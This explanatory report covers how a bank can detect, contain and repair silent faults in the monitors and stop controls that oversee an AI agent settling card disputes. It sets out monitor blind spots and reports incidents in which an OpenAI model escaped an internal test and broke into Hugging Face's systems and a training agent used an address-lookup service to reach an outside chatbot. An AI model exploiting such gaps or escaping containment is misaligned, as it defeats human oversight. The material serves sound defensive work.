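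The same report disclosed an instance in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions, according to a list of its contents in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). In a separate risk assessment, Anthropic listed internal monitoring among its safeguards and said it hoped to improve the coverage.

### Why nobody noticed sooner

When few alerts arrive, it is easy to assume that nothing is wrong. The clearest evidence comes from the blackout, when operators believed the grid was in a satisfactory state because they had no alarms to the contrary. At Starling, nobody routinely checked the number of alerts. Metro Bank and JPMorgan probably never had a shortage of alerts to notice, because their systems kept monitoring other accounts and exchanges. If the card-dispute analysts get all their alerts in one list, they may not notice that none come from the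 mobile app.

The faults at Metro Bank and Starling also dated from when the banks introduced their systems, and JPMorgan's went back at least to 2014, around the time it adopted new surveillance software, so there may have been no sudden drop for anyone to spot. If the card-dispute bank had never connected its mobile app, staff would consider 151 alerts a day normal, and a warning about unusual changes would never go off.

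Metro Bank and JPMorgan found their problems partly by luck, Metro Bank while upgrading another system and JPMorgan while connecting another exchange. If Metro Bank had tested its upgrade and fixed the error a year later, it would have rejected about 16 million more transactions at the July 2019 rate. Starling found its problem through a deliberate review of its screening process, which is better evidence for reviewing monitors, although the review came more than five years late.

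People often had the information but not the standing to get anything changed, a weakness that effective challenge is supposed to prevent. Junior staff at Metro Bank investigated the rejected records, wrote reports and raised the issue repeatedly. At FirstEnergy, the IT staff knew the servers had failed and the operators had clues that something was wrong, but for most of an hour neither group told the other. Hiring more reviewers would not have solved either problem.

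Checks that cover only part of a system can make things worse by giving people false confidence. JPMorgan's quarterly check missed the broken feeds, and FirstEnergy's diagnostics confirmed that programs were running but didn't show whether they were producing alarms. The green light that a technician sees each morning at the card-dispute bank is similarly limited evidence.

The cases differ most in how quickly harm could follow. FirstEnergy's alarm failure lasted less than two hours before the blackout, while the banks' faults lasted for years. For the card-dispute bank, a long partial fault would usually be worse than a short complete one. If the monitor stopped completely for 88 minutes, the agent would settle about 611 disputes and take about one harmful action that the monitor would otherwise have caught. Leaving the mobile app disconnected for three years would let through more than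 5,000 such actions. The opposite could be true for an agent that trades securities, which can lose large sums in minutes.

None of the four older cases involved drift in the data or a stop control that failed to act, so they provide no evidence about how often those faults occur. They may also understate how hard it is to notice when an AI monitor is missing data. Metro Bank's software rejected incomplete records and left them in a folder, where somebody could have counted them. A language-model judge that receives the gym dispute without the customer's emails may score the refusal 0.10 and leave no sign that anything was missing.

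## How can an organisation detect a fault in its monitoring?

An organisation can detect a fault by checking the monitor against evidence the monitor did not produce, such as an independent count of the AI's actions or a test case with a known answer. Each kind of check misses some faults, so a bank needs several. The bank should start by counting, because this takes little effort and finds missing data within a day.

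Suppose the card-dispute bank updates the feed that carries records from the log to the monitor. The new version drops any record larger than five megabytes, which hides 15% of the agent's actions from the monitor, or 1,500 disputes a day. In most of these disputes, the customer attached photographs or a long email chain. If harmful actions are as common in the hidden disputes as in the rest, the monitor now misses between six and seven harmful actions a day instead of four.

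The alert queue shrinks from 216 to about 184. A drop that large happens by chance on about five days a year, so a manager could easily ignore it on the first day.

### Signals that the monitor is running

The simplest check is a heartbeat, a short message that the scoring software sends to a separate system every minute while it is running. If three minutes pass without a message, that system pages an engineer. This works even when the scoring software has crashed. At the agent's average pace, about 21 disputes go unscored in those three minutes.

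A heartbeat finds crashes, power cuts and lost network connections. It can easily miss a frozen process, as FirstEnergy's checks did in 2003, because the program that sends the message may keep running after the scoring has stopped. The bank can reduce this risk by including the time of the latest score in each message. The agent settles a dispute about every nine seconds on average, so if the latest score is ten minutes old on a weekday afternoon, something is wrong.

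The heartbeat check would not detect the five-megabyte fault, because the monitor still scores 8,500 disputes a day and its latest score is always recent.

Engineers should also switch the message off on purpose now and then, to see whether the page arrives.

### Reconciling actions taken with actions scored

In a reconciliation, staff compare the actions the agent took with the actions the monitor scored. They start with a list of settled disputes from a system that doesn't feed the monitor. The system that sends customers their decisions is a better source than payment records alone, because it records every refusal as well as every refund. Staff then match this list to the monitor's scores by dispute number.

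Comparing totals is quicker but less reliable. If the feed dropped 1,500 disputes and sent another 1,500 twice, both totals would be 10,000.

On the first day of the fault, the comparison shows that the monitor scored 8,500 of 10,000 disputes. The monitor should score every dispute, so staff don't have to work out whether the gap is due to chance. A few disputes are normally unmatched around midnight because the agent has settled them before the monitor has reached them, but they should match an hour later. An hourly comparison would show about 60 missing disputes in the first hour of the fault.

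Engineers can also use the unmatched disputes to find the cause. Sorting them by file size would show almost immediately that the large records are being lost, while sorting them by channel would show nothing unusual, because the website and the mobile app both lose large records.

Reconciliation can't find bad scoring or a wrong threshold. It also misses a record that arrived without its documents, unless staff count the documents as well as the records. Staff can also compare the alerts that the monitor created with the alerts that analysts opened, which would reveal the alerts about business cards that went to a departed analyst's inbox.

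Getting a complete list of actions may be the hardest part. Participants in NIST's workshops told Rao and colleagues that logging is difficult when a system runs across many machines, and that employers don't always know which AI tools their staff use. If one branch started settling disputes with its own AI tool, those decisions might be missing from both lists, which would still match.

### Seeded tests of the monitor

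A seeded test of the monitor works like a seeded test of the analysts, except that the test cases have to enter the system before the monitor. The tester picks ten real disputes at random, changes the names and personal details, and files the copies from test accounts, each through the same website, app or phone line as the original. A script takes the agent's place and gives each case a harmful answer, such as refusing a refund that the bank owes. The monitor then receives these records along with everyone else's, and the tester looks up what happened to each one.

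Each seeded case has an 85% chance of avoiding the hidden part. The chance that at least one of the ten lands in it is:

1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 80%

If the tester sends ten new seeds the next day, the chance of finding the fault rises to 96%. Smaller faults take more seeds to find. If the feed hid only 4% of actions, the tester would have a one-in-three chance of finding the fault with ten seeds and would need 74 for a 95% chance.

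These figures depend on choosing the cases at random. Ten short, text-only disputes would all be smaller than five megabytes, so they would all reach the monitor no matter how often the tester repeated the test.

A seed that lands in the hidden part reveals the fault only if the tester checks whether the monitor scored it. A missing alert may simply be one of the 20% of harmful cases that a working monitor fails to flag. With ten seeds a day, a working monitor would fail to flag at least one on 89% of days. The feed fault lowers the expected number of flagged seeds only from 8 to 6.8, which the tester could hardly tell from chance. The tester would need about 80 seeds to have the same 80% chance of noticing the fault from alerts alone, with a false alarm in no more than one test in 20.

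The tester can therefore learn different things from different results:

| Result for a seeded case | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| No score | The record never reached the monitor, or scoring has stopped |
| Score below 0.70 | An ordinary miss, unless this happens too often |
| Score of 0.70 or more, but no alert | Someone has changed the threshold, or the alert software has failed |
| Alert exists, but no analyst received it | A delivery fault |

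Low scores become more informative as results accumulate. Ten seeded test cases a day add up to 300 a month, and a working monitor should flag about 240 of them, usually between 226 and 254. If it flags only 210, the classifier has probably got worse at recognising harmful actions.

Seeds are least useful for detecting new problems. The tester can only write harmful answers that someone has already thought of, so if a vendor's update causes the agent to make a new kind of mistake, the seeds won't include it.

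### How to keep test cases from affecting customers

If the bank handled a test case as a genuine dispute, it might take money from a merchant or lower a customer's credit limit. To prevent this, the tester should use accounts that belong to the bank and a merchant that doesn't exist. The payment system should block transfers for those accounts, and the link to the card network should block their claims. Both blocks have to come after the point where the record goes to the monitor, or the test would miss part of that route.

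The tester should keep the list of test cases separate from the records. If a test record contained the word "test", a language-model judge might score it differently, and an engineer might filter such records out to save money. The payment system can check the list without revealing it to the monitor.

Analysts would also need 80 minutes a day to read eight flagged test cases, so software can withdraw each one as soon as it reaches the right queue. The bank then has to remove the test cases from everything else that uses dispute records, including complaint figures, reports to regulators and the data that engineers use to retrain the classifier. It makes sense to start with one $1 dispute and follow it all the way through before sending ten a day.

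### Sampling below the alert threshold

Analysts can also read some of the disputes that the monitor didn't flag. This finds harmful actions that the monitor scored too low, including kinds of mistake that nobody thought to seed.

Harmful actions are so rare that finding none in a small random sample proves little. If analysts read 300 unflagged disputes and find nothing wrong, the bank can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1% (3 ÷ 300, by a common rule of thumb). With roughly 9,800 unflagged disputes a day, a 1% rate would mean 98 harmful actions a day, about 25 times the usual four.

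The bank can find more missed harmful actions by reading more of the disputes that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 500 disputes a day score between 0.40 and 0.70, and these include three of the four harmful actions the monitor misses each day. If analysts read 50 of the 500 each day, they will find a harmful action about every three days, compared with about every seven weeks if they read unflagged disputes at random. They should still read a few disputes with very low scores, because a badly broken classifier might score a harmful action at 0.05.

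The tester should draw the sample from the full list of settled disputes, as in reconciliation. A sample from the monitor's own records would miss the 1,500 hidden disputes, because those records don't contain them. A random sample of 50 disputes without alerts, drawn from the full list, would include seven or eight with no score.

Reading files takes a lot of staff time, and the correct answer may not be known for months. Rao and colleagues cite research finding that correct labels for live cases are often "delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". It takes less work to watch for changes in the disputes. If the share with photographed receipts rises from 5% to 40% in a month, the classifier is receiving cases unlike those it was trained on. The bank can detect this change without reading any files, but it still needs people to check whether the scores have become less accurate.

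### Comparison with a second monitor

A bank that runs both a classifier and a language-model judge can use each to check the other. Every day it counts the disputes that only the classifier flagged and those that only the judge flagged. If each monitor flags 2% of harmless actions and their false alarms are independent, each count is normally about 200.

Suppose an engineer raises the classifier's threshold to 0.90, and it flags only 0.5% of harmless actions. The number of disputes that only the classifier flagged falls to about 50, while the number that only the judge flagged stays near 200. The two monitors disagree on about 250 disputes a day instead of 400. A manager who tracked only the total would see more agreement and might conclude that monitoring had improved, so the bank should track the two counts separately.

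A change in either count doesn't show which monitor is at fault. Merchants may have changed their paperwork, or the judge's vendor may have released an update. Somebody has to read a few of the disputed cases to find out.

The comparison also misses any fault that affects both monitors. If the judge and the classifier receive records from the same feed, neither gets the large files, and they still disagree about the rest at the usual rate. Giving the judge its own connection to the case files would solve this, because the bank would then see 1,500 disputes a day that the judge had scored and the classifier had not.

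### Drills of the stop control

The other checks don't involve the stop control, so it needs its own test. In a drill, the duty manager orders a stop at a time the agent's team doesn't know in advance. An observer records when the order went out and when the agent settled its last dispute. The observer takes the settlement time from the system that sends customers their decisions, because the stop control's screen may show that the agent has stopped while a second copy of the agent keeps working. The observer also checks that staff have received the waiting disputes. A ten-minute stop would delay about 70 disputes, which few customers would notice.

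OpenAI published a detailed example of this kind of testing on 18 November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains how the company controls its most advanced models from training to release. It trains them in isolated environments with three layers of protection, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). A sandbox limits what the model may do, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and network controls cut the whole group of computers off from the internet. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to break through these layers.

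Staged break-out attempts mainly test the containment, but they can also work as seeded tests of a monitor. The company knows exactly when each attempt happened, so it can check whether the monitor reported it.

Continuous testing does not find every gap. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reported that OpenAI had introduced continuous security testing by August. The company did so after one of its models escaped an internal test and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. On 20 September, an agent in training still found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot by misusing the service that looks up internet addresses. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began examining it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job, 日本時事新聞 reported. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation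 of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

This incident is good evidence for having a monitor as well as containment, and for timing the whole response. The dispute agent would settle more than 1,000 disputes in two and a half hours. A bank should set separate time targets for detecting a problem, alerting someone, deciding what to do and stopping the agent, then measure all four in a drill. According to Maundrill, OpenAI designed its monitoring in August to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity.

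For the last step, OpenAI has built a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes how the system connects every job in which the company's researchers run a model. The system stops the computers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. The delay arises because the system briefly stores the result of each permission check, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay, according to 日本時事新聞. The dispute agent would settle about four disputes in 35 seconds. Because the 35 seconds are counted from the decision to intervene, a fast halt would not have shortened any time that staff spent deciding in September.

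Control Room also stops model output if Control Room itself fails. A bank could copy this by having the agent stop whenever it loses contact with the stop control. A minor network problem would then halt work on all disputes, but for card disputes a short delay is usually better than an agent nobody can stop. The bank can test this by disconnecting the control for a few minutes.

### How often to test

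Safety engineers have a simple formula for choosing how often to test a safeguard that can fail silently. It comes from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a chemical plant gets too high. The valve may go unused for years, so engineers test it at regular intervals to find hidden faults. They call this a proof test. HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, sets out the calculation, which in words is:

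average share of time out of action ≈ fault rate × test interval ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because a fault can begin at any time between two tests, so on average it lasts half an interval before the next test finds it. Engineers usually call the result the average probability of failure on demand. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, explain that it can also mean the average share of time that the safeguard is down, which is the more useful meaning for a monitor.

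If the bank's monitor develops two silent faults a year, the results are:

Weekly tests: 2 × (1/52) ÷ 2 ≈ 1.9%

Daily tests: 2 × (1/365) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.3%

Weekly tests therefore leave monitoring down for about seven days a year, and daily tests for about one. If the monitor catches nothing while it is down, downtime causes it to miss about 112 harmful actions a year with weekly tests and 16 with daily tests.

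The calculation assumes that faults occur at a steady rate. The rate of two a year is only an illustration, and a bank that changes its software every week may well have more faults. A bank can estimate its own rate from the faults it finds, but it will underestimate the rate if its tests are poor.

The formula is also accurate only when the result is small. With one test a year, it gives 2 × 1 ÷ 2, or 100%, which can't be right because the monitor works until its first fault. A more exact calculation gives about 57%.

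A more serious problem is the assumption that every test finds every fault. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, called this overly optimistic for many industrial uses, where a realistic test may be impractical or even dangerous. The trade article *Safety* uses the term "proof test coverage" for the share of hidden faults that a test can find. Suppose the bank's daily tests can find 70% of faults and only a yearly review finds the rest. The monitor would have an undiscovered fault about 25% of the time, and running the same tests every hour would hardly reduce that figure.

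HSE shows the same effect with a valve that engineers can test fully only every four years. With only the full test, the valve is out of action 3.2% of the time. Adding a partial test every three months cuts this to 1.5%, but even constant partial testing could not cut it below 1.4%. The bank would gain more from adding a different kind of test than from running its existing test more often.

The simple formula leaves out repair time. The fuller formulas in *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) add the average repair time to half the test interval. If each repair takes six days, two faults a year add 12 days, so monitoring is down for 13 days a year with daily tests and 19 with weekly ones. Lundteigen and Rausand count known downtime only if the equipment keeps running during the repair. By that rule, the bank doesn't count the 12 days if it pauses the agent during repairs.

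The fuller formulas also account for faults that disable two safeguards at once. If 30% of the bank's faults are in a feed that both monitors share, the bank would have no working monitor at least 0.6% of the time with weekly tests, however good the second monitor is.

One assumption of the industrial formula clearly doesn't fit the dispute monitor, which faces 20 harmful actions a day. HSE restricts the formula to safeguards that a plant needs no more than once a year, because the aim is to find a fault before an emergency occurs. The downtime figures still hold, but even with daily tests, the bank should expect some harmful actions to get through during every fault.

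### Who should run the tests?

There is no agreed standard to follow. Rao and colleagues held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers, and their report for NIST describes a lack of standards against which to check monitoring. It also leaves open who should monitor and how often. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The report documents problems without prescribing a method, so a bank has to design its own schedule. A reasonable one for the card-dispute bank might be:

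| Check | How often | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | Every minute | Software, with an engineer on call |
| Reconciliation | Every hour | Operations staff outside the agent's team |
| Seeded cases | Ten a day | A tester in the risk function |
| Reading below the threshold | 50 a day | Analysts, with cases the tester has chosen |
| Comparison of two monitors | Daily | The risk function |
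| Stop drill | Monthly, and after any major change | The duty manager, with an observer from the risk function |

The engineers who built the monitor can look after the heartbeat, because it is mostly automated. They shouldn't choose the seeded cases or know which ones are coming, since they know better than anyone what the monitor handles well. The duty manager should carry out the stop drill in person, because they would have to stop the agent in an emergency. Night staff need a turn at the drill as well. Reading 50 disputes takes more than eight hours a day, by far the most of any item, so a smaller bank might read ten.

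A test is useful only if someone responds to the result. Participants in NIST's workshops were unsure what the plan was when monitoring found an anomaly, and Rao and colleagues also record calls for fixed limits that trigger a review or correction. The bank could send any dispute that remains unmatched after two hours to an engineer, and call the duty manager if there are more than 50. If the bank sets these limits in advance, staff won't have to debate during an incident whether 1,500 missing disputes are serious.

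The risk function can test these arrangements too, by blocking 1% of the monitor's records for an hour without telling the staff who run the checks. About four disputes would go unscored, and the tester can read them so that no customer suffers. If nobody has asked about the missing records by the next morning, the hourly reconciliation isn't working.

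## How should monitoring be restored, and how is the repair verified?

When a monitor fails, the bank should first limit what the AI can do unmonitored. It should then repair the monitor, confirm with test cases that the repair works, and review the actions that nobody checked. The repair is often the quickest part. Deciding whether the AI may keep running and finding the harm it did during the fault are usually harder.

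Suppose the card-dispute bank matches its lists of disputes only once a week, so the feed update hides 15% of the agent's actions for six days before anyone notices. When staff discover at 9 a.m. on a Monday that records are missing, the agent has already settled 9,000 disputes unmonitored and is still settling more.

### Containing the fault

At first, staff know only that records are missing, not which ones or why. The duty manager should stop the agent completely while engineers look for a pattern in the missing records. Stopping it for an hour delays about 417 disputes, but the delay is worth accepting to find out how far the fault extends. Once the engineers see that only large records are missing, the manager can hold the disputes with large records and restart the agent for everything else.

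Before changing anything, the engineers should copy the feed's settings, its error messages and the list of missing disputes, because a restart can erase the evidence of what went wrong. If the log deletes entries after 30 days, somebody also has to suspend the deletion, or the bank may have no records to review.

### Halt the agent or let it continue?

A working monitor and its analysts stop about 11 of the day's 20 harmful actions. With 15% of disputes hidden, they stop between one and two fewer. The bank has three main choices until the repair is ready:

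| Choice | Cost per day |
|---|---|
| Halt the agent completely | 10,000 disputes wait, or more than 200 analysts settle them |
| Hold only the large disputes | 1,500 disputes wait, or about 31 analysts settle them |
| Let the agent continue unchanged | Between one and two more harmful actions get through |

Holding the large disputes is the best choice if the repair takes two days. About 3,000 customers wait a little longer, and no further disputes go unmonitored. If the repair takes two months, the bank will have to hire analysts or find another way to monitor large disputes, because customers can't wait that long for their money and the bank could miss legal deadlines for answering the disputes.

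Deciding whether to halt the agent is harder when the monitor fails completely. Letting the agent continue would allow about 11 more harmful actions a day, but halting it would delay 10,000 customers. Halting is better for a few hours, since most customers won't notice the delay. After several days, the delay starts to cause harm too.

The bank can reduce that harm by substituting other controls, but some substitutes are much weaker than they sound. With no alerts to read, the analysts have a combined 36 hours free each day, enough to read 216 disputes. If they pick disputes at random, they'll find a harmful action about once every three days, compared with 11 a day when the monitor works. The bank could truthfully tell its board that "staff are checking a sample by hand" while the agent was almost unsupervised.

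Restricting the agent is more effective. The bank could let it pay small refunds but hold every refusal and every large refund until the monitor is working again. This keeps wrongful refusals from reaching customers and limits wrongful payouts to small amounts. If the bank already has a second monitor with its own connection to the case files, using it would be better still.

Other agents need different rules. If an agent blocks payments from stolen cards, halting it lets those payments through, so the bank might keep it running without a monitor or replace it with a simple spending limit. A trading agent should stop automatically when its monitor does, because losses build up quickly. The bank should make these choices before launch, when nobody is under pressure.

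### Who should have the authority?

More people should be able to stop the agent than to let it continue unmonitored. At the card-dispute bank, the duty manager can stop it when any tester or engineer reports missing records, without waiting for confirmation. A false alarm would delay only a few hundred disputes.

The head of card disputes shouldn't be the only person who can approve running the agent without its monitor, because a halt hurts that department. The head of risk should also have to agree in writing, and the agreement should limit what the agent may do and state when the permission ends. If nobody renews the permission, the agent stops, even if that's because the risk head can't be reached at 3 a.m.

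However, a cautious risk head can keep the agent idle for days without their own department suffering from the delay. A bank can address this by referring any halt longer than a day to an executive who is responsible for both the delays and the harm.

### What the OCC and the EU expect

The resilience pillar of the OCC's examiner framework covers a bank's ability to "detect, contain, recover from, and remediate" AI failures while critical business continues. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may document and test its arrangements for each stage, including suspension and escalation, for more consequential or autonomous uses. It may also record before deployment what circumstances could require human review or suspension. A loss of monitoring for more than fifteen minutes would be a sensible one to include.

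The resilience component also covers fallback processes and outside AI agents that use the bank's channels. For example, customers' AI assistants might start filing disputes with fifty attachments each, so a size limit that once affected few records could suddenly affect thousands.

All of this is optional for banks. The framework is about failures of AI systems, so applying it to a failed monitor is partly an inference, though the bank needs its monitor to contain the agent. In its draft guidance of June 2026, the Reserve Bank of India asks for both kill switches to stop AI and manual or backup arrangements to carry on without it, according to Indusface's *An AI Kill Switch Is Only Half the Control*.

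The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the European Union's law on how financial firms handle technology failures, is binding. It applies to information and communication technology generally, so a bank doesn't have to decide whether its monitor is a model or what kind of AI it uses. Firms must have plans to contain incidents and recover from them, and test those plans at least once a year. They must also regularly test their mechanisms for detecting problems. During recovery, they must do the checks and reconciliations needed to keep data accurate.

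### When must a bank report the fault?

DORA requires banks to report "major" incidents to their regulator. It defines an incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of a firm's systems and harms its data or services. A feed that silently loses records plausibly qualifies, because the monitor's data are incomplete, but a bank could argue that no service failed and no system was insecure.

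The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) defines "major". The incident must affect critical services, such as systems that support an important function or financial services that need authorisation. It must also either involve certain kinds of malicious access or meet at least two of the other thresholds. Three of these are especially relevant to the card-dispute bank if it uses its agent in Dublin:

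| Criterion | Threshold, any one of | The five-megabyte fault |
|---|---|---|
| Customers and transactions | More than 10% of the service's customers, more than 100,000 customers, or more than 10% of average daily transactions by number or value | Met if the 1,500 hidden disputes a day count as "affected" |
| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints from different customers, likely failure to meet regulatory requirements, or a material loss of customers | Probably not met yet |
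| Duration | An incident longer than 24 hours, or more than two hours' downtime for services that support critical functions | Met, at six days |

The remaining criteria concern geographical spread, data losses and economic impact. The regulation measures duration from when an incident began, so a fault that goes unnoticed for a week has already met the duration threshold when someone finds it. It is less clear whether the hidden disputes count as affected, since the agent settled all of them and most of the decisions were right. A cautious bank would report the fault, and one that decides not to should record its reasons and watch for a repeat. Smaller incidents with the same apparent cause count as one major incident if they happen at least twice in six months and together meet the test.

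The deadlines are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025):

| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Initial notification | Within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it |
| Intermediate report | Within 72 hours of the initial notification, even if nothing has changed, with an update once normal activity resumes |
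| Final report | Within one month of the latest intermediate report |

If the Dublin staff become aware of the fault at 9 a.m. on Monday and classify it as major at 3 p.m., the notification is due by 7 p.m. If they don't classify it until 8 a.m. on Tuesday, they have only an hour left. If they take more than 24 hours to classify it, they again have four hours from the classification. Oddly, a bank that classifies a fault after 25 hours therefore has longer to write its notification than one that does so after 23. Weekends and bank holidays don't extend the deadline for either of the first two reports.

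If a major incident affects customers' financial interests, the bank must also tell its customers without undue delay what happened and what it has done about it.

### The repair that made things worse at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, staff at the US brokerage Knight Capital tried to repair a faulty trading system while it was still sending orders. The case is a good warning about repairs, although the faulty system was not a monitor.

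Knight's system divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). That server still held Power Peg, old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005, Knight had also moved the function Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and had not retested Power Peg afterward.

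Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From 8:01, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of staff, naming the order system and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

The eighth server then kept sending orders for trades it had already completed. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the monitoring tool didn't display the limit, sent no automatic alerts and couldn't stop the orders. It also lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedures for when staff should disconnect a malfunctioning system.

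The technology team looked for the cause while the orders continued. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers then ran the old code and began failing in the same way as the eighth.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. It lost over $460 million, and the SEC didn't estimate how much the attempted repair added to the loss. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under the SEC's market access rule, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

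Removing a recent update is normally a sensible way to fix a new fault, but the removal should be tested away from the live system first. Knight's staff misjudged which servers were faulty and tested their theory on a live system. If they had disconnected the system first, a wrong guess would have delayed the repair without causing more trades. The card-dispute engineers may also be tempted to remove the feed update at once. They should hold the large disputes and test the removal on a copy of the feed before changing the live one.

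### Repairing the cause

The quickest repair would be to raise the feed's limit from five megabytes to ten. Most large records would then reach the monitor, but the feed would still drop anything above ten megabytes without an alert. A better repair would have the feed raise an alarm whenever it can't deliver a record, and hold the dispute until someone deals with the alarm. Engineers should also check whether the bank's other monitors use the same feed software. The money laundering monitor may have lost records too.

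Knight had made this mistake before 2012. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that one system and added an item to a checklist, but didn't ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. The SEC concluded that Knight had "reacted to the events narrowly" by preventing only a repeat of the same problem.

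DORA requires firms to identify, document and address the root causes of incidents. An EU technical standard under the Act also requires them to test systems after maintenance and have a way of undoing a change that fails. Firms may make emergency changes with adequate safeguards, but must assess and approve them afterwards. This is a reasonable compromise for a monitor because waiting a week for a committee would leave the bank holding 10,500 large disputes.

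### Proving that the repair works

The bank should verify the repair by sending test cases along the whole route that real disputes take and checking that each one gets a score. The feed's status light is green after the repair, but it was also green throughout the six days when the feed was losing records, so it is no better evidence than FirstEnergy's diagnostic checks were in 2003.

The number of test cases depends on how small a remaining fault the bank wants to rule out. If the feed still skipped 5% of records, the chance that 59 randomly chosen cases would all get through is:

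0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%

A clean result would therefore happen less than one time in 20. If all 59 cases are scored, the bank can be 95% confident that the feed skips fewer than 5% of records. Ruling out smaller faults takes many more cases:

| Test cases, all scored | Share still skipped is below (95% confidence) | Unmonitored disputes a day at that share |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 15% | 1,500 |
| 59 | 5% | 500 |
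| 299 | 1% | 100 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10 |

Fifty-nine cases are enough to show that most of the fault is gone, but they could easily miss a remaining fault that hides 200 disputes a day. The bank can use 299 cases if it has a script to create them.

If one case goes missing, the repair has failed, and engineers need to find out why rather than simply run another batch. If monitoring still skipped 5% of records, a team that tried ten separate batches would have about a 39% chance of getting at least one with no missing cases, and might report only that one.

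The tester should add cases aimed at the known fault, such as records just below and just above five megabytes, and one much larger. A random batch of 59 would contain only about nine large records, perhaps none above ten megabytes, so it might not reveal that a repair had only raised the limit.

These tests show that records arrive and receive scores, but the scores could still be wrong. If the tester gives all 59 cases harmful answers, a working monitor should flag about 47, usually between 41 and 53. The tester also needs to check that those alerts reach an analyst's queue. Once real disputes are flowing again, the hourly reconciliation can count every missing record, which is better evidence of coverage than any sample. But the bank can run the test cases before customers depend on the repair.

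### A parallel run

In a parallel run, the bank operates the repaired feed alongside the version from before the faulty update for a week and compares the results. Each feed sends its records to a separate copy of the classifier, but analysts see only one set of alerts. The classifier gives the same score to the same record, so almost any difference comes from the feeds. A language-model judge's scores can vary for the same record, so engineers should compare the records that reach it instead of its scores.

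Running both versions for a week gives the bank about 70,000 disputes to compare, including weekend ones. The comparison won't reveal a fault that both versions share, or one that appears only in the January rush after Christmas. The bank also pays to score each dispute twice, which is cheap with a classifier but may not be with a language model.

The bank can release the large disputes once the test cases pass, without holding them for the whole week. Spreading the release over two or three days is better, because releasing all 3,000 at once would add about 65 alerts to the queue, or 11 hours of work, and the analysts might rush.

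### When the monitor needs revalidation

A repair that only restores the old feed doesn't change how the classifier works, so testing the route is probably enough. But if engineers solve the size problem by shrinking customers' photographs, every record will arrive and the classifier will have to read blurred receipts. Validators should then rerun a set of disputes with known answers. If the classifier used to flag 160 of 200 harmful cases and now flags 140, the bank will miss about two more harmful actions a day, even though the feed works.

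The Federal Reserve says the timing of validation depends on how often and how extensively a model changes, among other factors. The guidance allows urgent use before validation is complete, so the bank could turn the monitor back on immediately, warn analysts about the blurred receipts, and keep holding large refunds until the validators finish.

### Looking back at the 9,000 disputes

The bank has to wait for the test results before using the repaired monitor to score the disputes it missed, since a faulty feed might drop the large records again. In the meantime, analysts can start reading the largest refusals.

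If harmful actions are as common among the 9,000 disputes as elsewhere, about 18 are harmful. The look-back then goes like this:

| Stage | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| In the 9,000 disputes | about 18 |
| Flagged when the monitor rescores them (80%) | about 14 |
| Confirmed by analysts (70% of those flagged) | about 10 |
| Still undiscovered | about 8 |

Rescoring also produces about 180 false alarms, so analysts have 194 alerts to read, which takes about 32 hours. They can then refund the customers whom the agent wrongly refused and reimburse any charges the refusals caused. If it is too late to claim the money from the merchant, the bank should pay, because it caused the delay.

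Disputes with many photographs and emails may be more complicated than most, so the true number of harmful actions could be higher. The bank can estimate the total from what its analysts confirm:

10 ÷ (0.80 × 0.70) ≈ 18

This estimate is rough because, with only ten confirmed cases, chance alone could put the true total anywhere between about 9 and 33. The calculation also assumes that the monitor and the analysts do as well on large files as on small ones, which the bank can check with seeded cases.

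### What about the remaining eight?

The bank can't tell which disputes contain the other eight harmful actions, but it can search further. Each row below starts from the eight that remain, so the results overlap and can't simply be added together:

| Further step | Staff time | Harmful actions found |
|---|---|---|
| A second analyst reads all 194 alerts | 32 hours | about 3 |
| Analysts read the 450 disputes that scored between 0.40 and 0.70 | 75 hours | about 2 |
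| Analysts read every dispute that scored below 0.40 | about 1,400 hours | fewer than 1 |
| The bank offers the 2,700 refused customers a review by a person | about 23 hours, if 5% of them accept | perhaps 2 |

The second reading finds the most errors for the effort, although it will find fewer if both analysts struggle with the same cases. Writing to customers is also worthwhile because they can point out things the file may not show, such as an email that the agent ignored. Like appeals, though, the letters won't reveal wrongful payouts.

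There is a fair argument for stopping after the first look-back, because about eight of these 18 harmful actions would have got past the monitor and its analysts even if the feed had never failed. The look-back has therefore returned the bank to its usual standard, and spending 32 more hours on any other group of alerts would probably find just as many errors.

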